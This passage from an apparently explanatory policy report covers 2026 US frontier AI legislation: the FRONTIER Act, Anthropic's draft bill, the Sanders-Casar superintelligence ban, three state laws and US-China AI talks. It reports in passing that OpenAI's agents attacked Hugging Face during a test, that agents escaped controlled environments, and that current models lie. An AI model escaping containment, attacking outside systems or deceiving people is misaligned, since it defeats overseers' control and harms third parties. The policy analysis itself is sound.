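| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an independent auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
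| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, who may see unredacted records at any time |

The verifier would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. This test can be strict, since a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which the benefits would have to outweigh. But no one has an agreed way to estimate such a chance, and a verifier who thought it was one in a billion could approve almost anything. The test also sets no upper limit on the risk, so a model expected to produce enough cures could pass with a chance of extinction that the public would never accept.

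If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

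The power over development and internal use matters most for loss of control, because control can be lost before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report that attack, because it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. It is much less clear that the Secretary could have stopped the model, because the attack did little economic damage and the Secretary would have had to find that far worse harm was imminent.

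Officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but not lower it, so the bill would become easier to avoid as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then after two years a company could match today's 10²⁶ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the bill. The MIRI treaty would forbid any training above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the bill's threshold.

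Even so, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls it the most promising proposal so far. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he praises it for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards that would soon be out of date. The advocacy group ARI objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no way to report violations and that the bill would still override state safeguards. Trahan's office says the preemption clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The clause has no three-year limit, unlike the one in the June draft.

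In September, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was writing a rival safety bill in the Senate with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and to let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state laws.

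### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It has the same threshold for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act and the same 72-hour deadline for evaluators to report an imminent danger. The bills differ mainly in who could stop a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could halt one on its own.

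Many safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The government had already stopped models once without a special law. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The FRONTIER Act would also rule out improvised action like this, but it would let the Secretary act first and leave the company to challenge the order afterwards.

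Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court order as a guard against abuse of a large power. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that courts already act quickly in workplace safety and chemical emergencies. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

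Anthropic has reason to fear the executive branch, which banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and shut down its best models four months later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, grants that someone who cares about safety might weaken the emergency power if they didn't trust a president to use it fairly. He still thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, though it gives auditors better access to information.

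A judge's approval is a reasonable safeguard when a delay of a few days would do little harm, but not when a model may already be copying itself to other computers. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders seem a better compromise, because they take effect at once and expire after 45 days unless the Secretary can justify a longer order.

The second complaint was about the bill's preemption of state law. In June Anthropic had said that states should "retain full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong law, and critics did not think this bill was strong enough. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the anger and Cimino's promise that the company would rewrite the preemption clause to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that laboratories can shut down a model.

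Cimino also said that the draft had already changed in response to events. It would let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a model and require a report whenever a model broke out of containment and reached outside systems. Mowshowitz calls the court's power over internal use a big improvement and says it would have been a "complete non-starter" before the Hugging Face attack.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

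Only one of the main bills is openly a response to the fear of extinction. Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and released the text on 23 September. "AI is an existential threat to humanity," Sanders said in the press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints. He had other reasons too. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he mentions dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system, and in the press release he attacks the "oligarchs" who run AI companies.

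The bill has three main parts:

- It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke the ban.
- It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before they developed a model and get approval before they released it.
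- It would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent it abroad.

The definition of superintelligence in Bernie Sanders's proposed ban changed in three weeks. An early summary from his office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that test already. The later press release covers only AI that exceeds people across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

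Casar also wants to ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, and modify the system's own functions. Companies would find this hard to obey because they have not managed to stop their current models from lying. A strict regulator could use the clause to shut down systems already on sale, although Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

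Several people who build AI support the ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path, and a safety researcher at OpenAI also signed. Both appear in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story that describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Some people who fear superintelligence did not want this bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

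### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will control both from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits.

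Hubinger and Coxon fear recursive self-improvement most, so this change suggests that the September warnings had some effect on the drafting. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

The AI measures with the best prospects in the old Congress dealt with China. Both Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to replace him as Speaker, wanted the annual defense bill to limit sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. They had a new reason after Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. According to Lau and colleagues, members hoped to add text from several bills, including an updated AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently bar Chinese buyers from the most advanced chips, even for remote use.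 Such a ban might slow Chinese AI and so make an American slowdown easier to defend, but its supporters were worried about espionage and military power.

### The three state laws

All three state laws apply to the companies that train the most powerful models, and all three rely mainly on disclosure.

- **California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. It makes the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn about dangers. Fines reach $1 million per violation.
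- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It also requires published safety plans but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million.
- **Illinois's SB 315** takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though these begin only in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

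These laws make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model or quietly drop a safety promise, but none of them bans anything like superintelligence or requires permission to train a model. Anthropic argued when it endorsed SB 53 that without the law, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The laws depend more on publicity and the threat of lawsuits than on fines, because a $1 million fine is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

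The alarm of 2026 did not produce the state AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before the Obernolte-Trahan draft appeared in early June. That was also before the Hugging Face attack. The governor signed the bill in July.

Legislators had catastrophe in mind when they wrote these laws, and California's definition includes a model that evades its developer's control. But that definition, like the federal bills that borrow from it, starts at about 50 deaths and also covers weapons and cyberattacks. Newsom presented SB 53 as a way to protect the public while letting the industry grow, a year after he vetoed Scott Wiener's stricter bill. Hochul stressed that the federal government had failed to set rules. Fear of extinction probably helped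 bring the subject to both governors' attention, through researchers and advocates who had spent years on it, but neither gave it as the reason for signing.

State officials became bolder in autumn 2026. On 18 September Newsom ordered his administration to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. They also asked the court to bar it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it could ensure that they would be "aligned with human values". That request goes much further than any of the three laws and is the clearest case of state officials acting on the fear of losing control of AI.

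Massachusetts legislators were working on their own frontier AI bill. Anthropic supported it, but OpenAI wanted wording closer to the Illinois law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Since the midterms, Democrats have held 30 governorships and gained full control of six more states, so more bills like this are likely.

### Talks with China

The president can negotiate with China without waiting for Congress. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, Sanders asked Trump to seek a ban on superintelligence, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". That same week, Trump told the United Nations he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

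The United States and China agreed to much less than Sanders or Khanna wanted. They set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put this in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

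The incident channel could be useful if an escaped American system attacked Chinese computers, since Beijing might otherwise mistake the attack for a deliberate one. The channel wouldn't stop anyone from building such a system. Neither government accepted a limit on training or agreed to inspections, which every treaty proposal needs. But the talks weaken the claim that Beijing would never discuss human control of AI. They may also matter in Congress, because Casar said some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries join it.

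### Why Congress has not passed a law

Congress was slow to act partly because voters gave AI a low priority. In the same week in September that Sanders called for a ban, the House passed a bill on data center electricity costs by 417 votes to 3. Members can act quickly on AI when they expect voters to punish them for inaction. But Congress often passes technical laws that few voters care about, so low priority can't be the whole explanation.

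Lobbying is a more popular explanation for why Congress has not acted. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) describes lawmakers facing heavy lobbying and a long record of getting stuck on technology, from privacy to social media. Yet the industry does want Congress to preempt state AI laws, and it has failed to get that since 2025. Its money was also less certain than it looked, as Mowshowitz reports that Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms. Lobbying probably did more to weaken the bills than to stop them, since companies that want a single national standard have some reason to help one pass.

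The China argument is a reason to oppose the Sanders-Casar bill but hardly applies to audits and incident reports. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act will keep the United States in the lead, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But Johnson applied the argument more widely, and in 2026 he decided which bills reached the House floor.

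Procedure also delayed legislation. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it up. Eleven bills cleared the Science Committee in July, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Congress then left Washington in October to campaign. In September, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to hurry, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. The calendar explains the lack of legislation that autumn, but not in 2024 or 2025.

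Disagreement among people who want rules best explains why Congress has not passed a law. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors in both parties, Anthropic wanted a law, and even Trump wanted Congress to replace state rules with a national one. They disagreed about what the states should give up in return. Republicans and most companies saw little point in a federal law that left state laws in place, while Democrats and safety groups would not trade working state laws for a weaker federal one. Safety groups became less willing to compromise as the danger seemed to grow. In October, Mowshowitz opposed concessions partly because Democrats were about to gain seats, and Bullock thought any new bill should go further than the FRONTIER Act because political opinion had moved toward safety since July. Rising fear may therefore have delayed a modest law by encouraging supporters of regulation to hold out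 for a stronger one.

Holding out could still fail, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to advance and Democrats will need four Republicans to reach that in 2027. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald reports that Trump has urged Congress to supersede state AI rules. He might accept some safety requirements in exchange, but Trahan's new version would let any state set stricter rules than the federal ones, which gives Trump little of what he wants.
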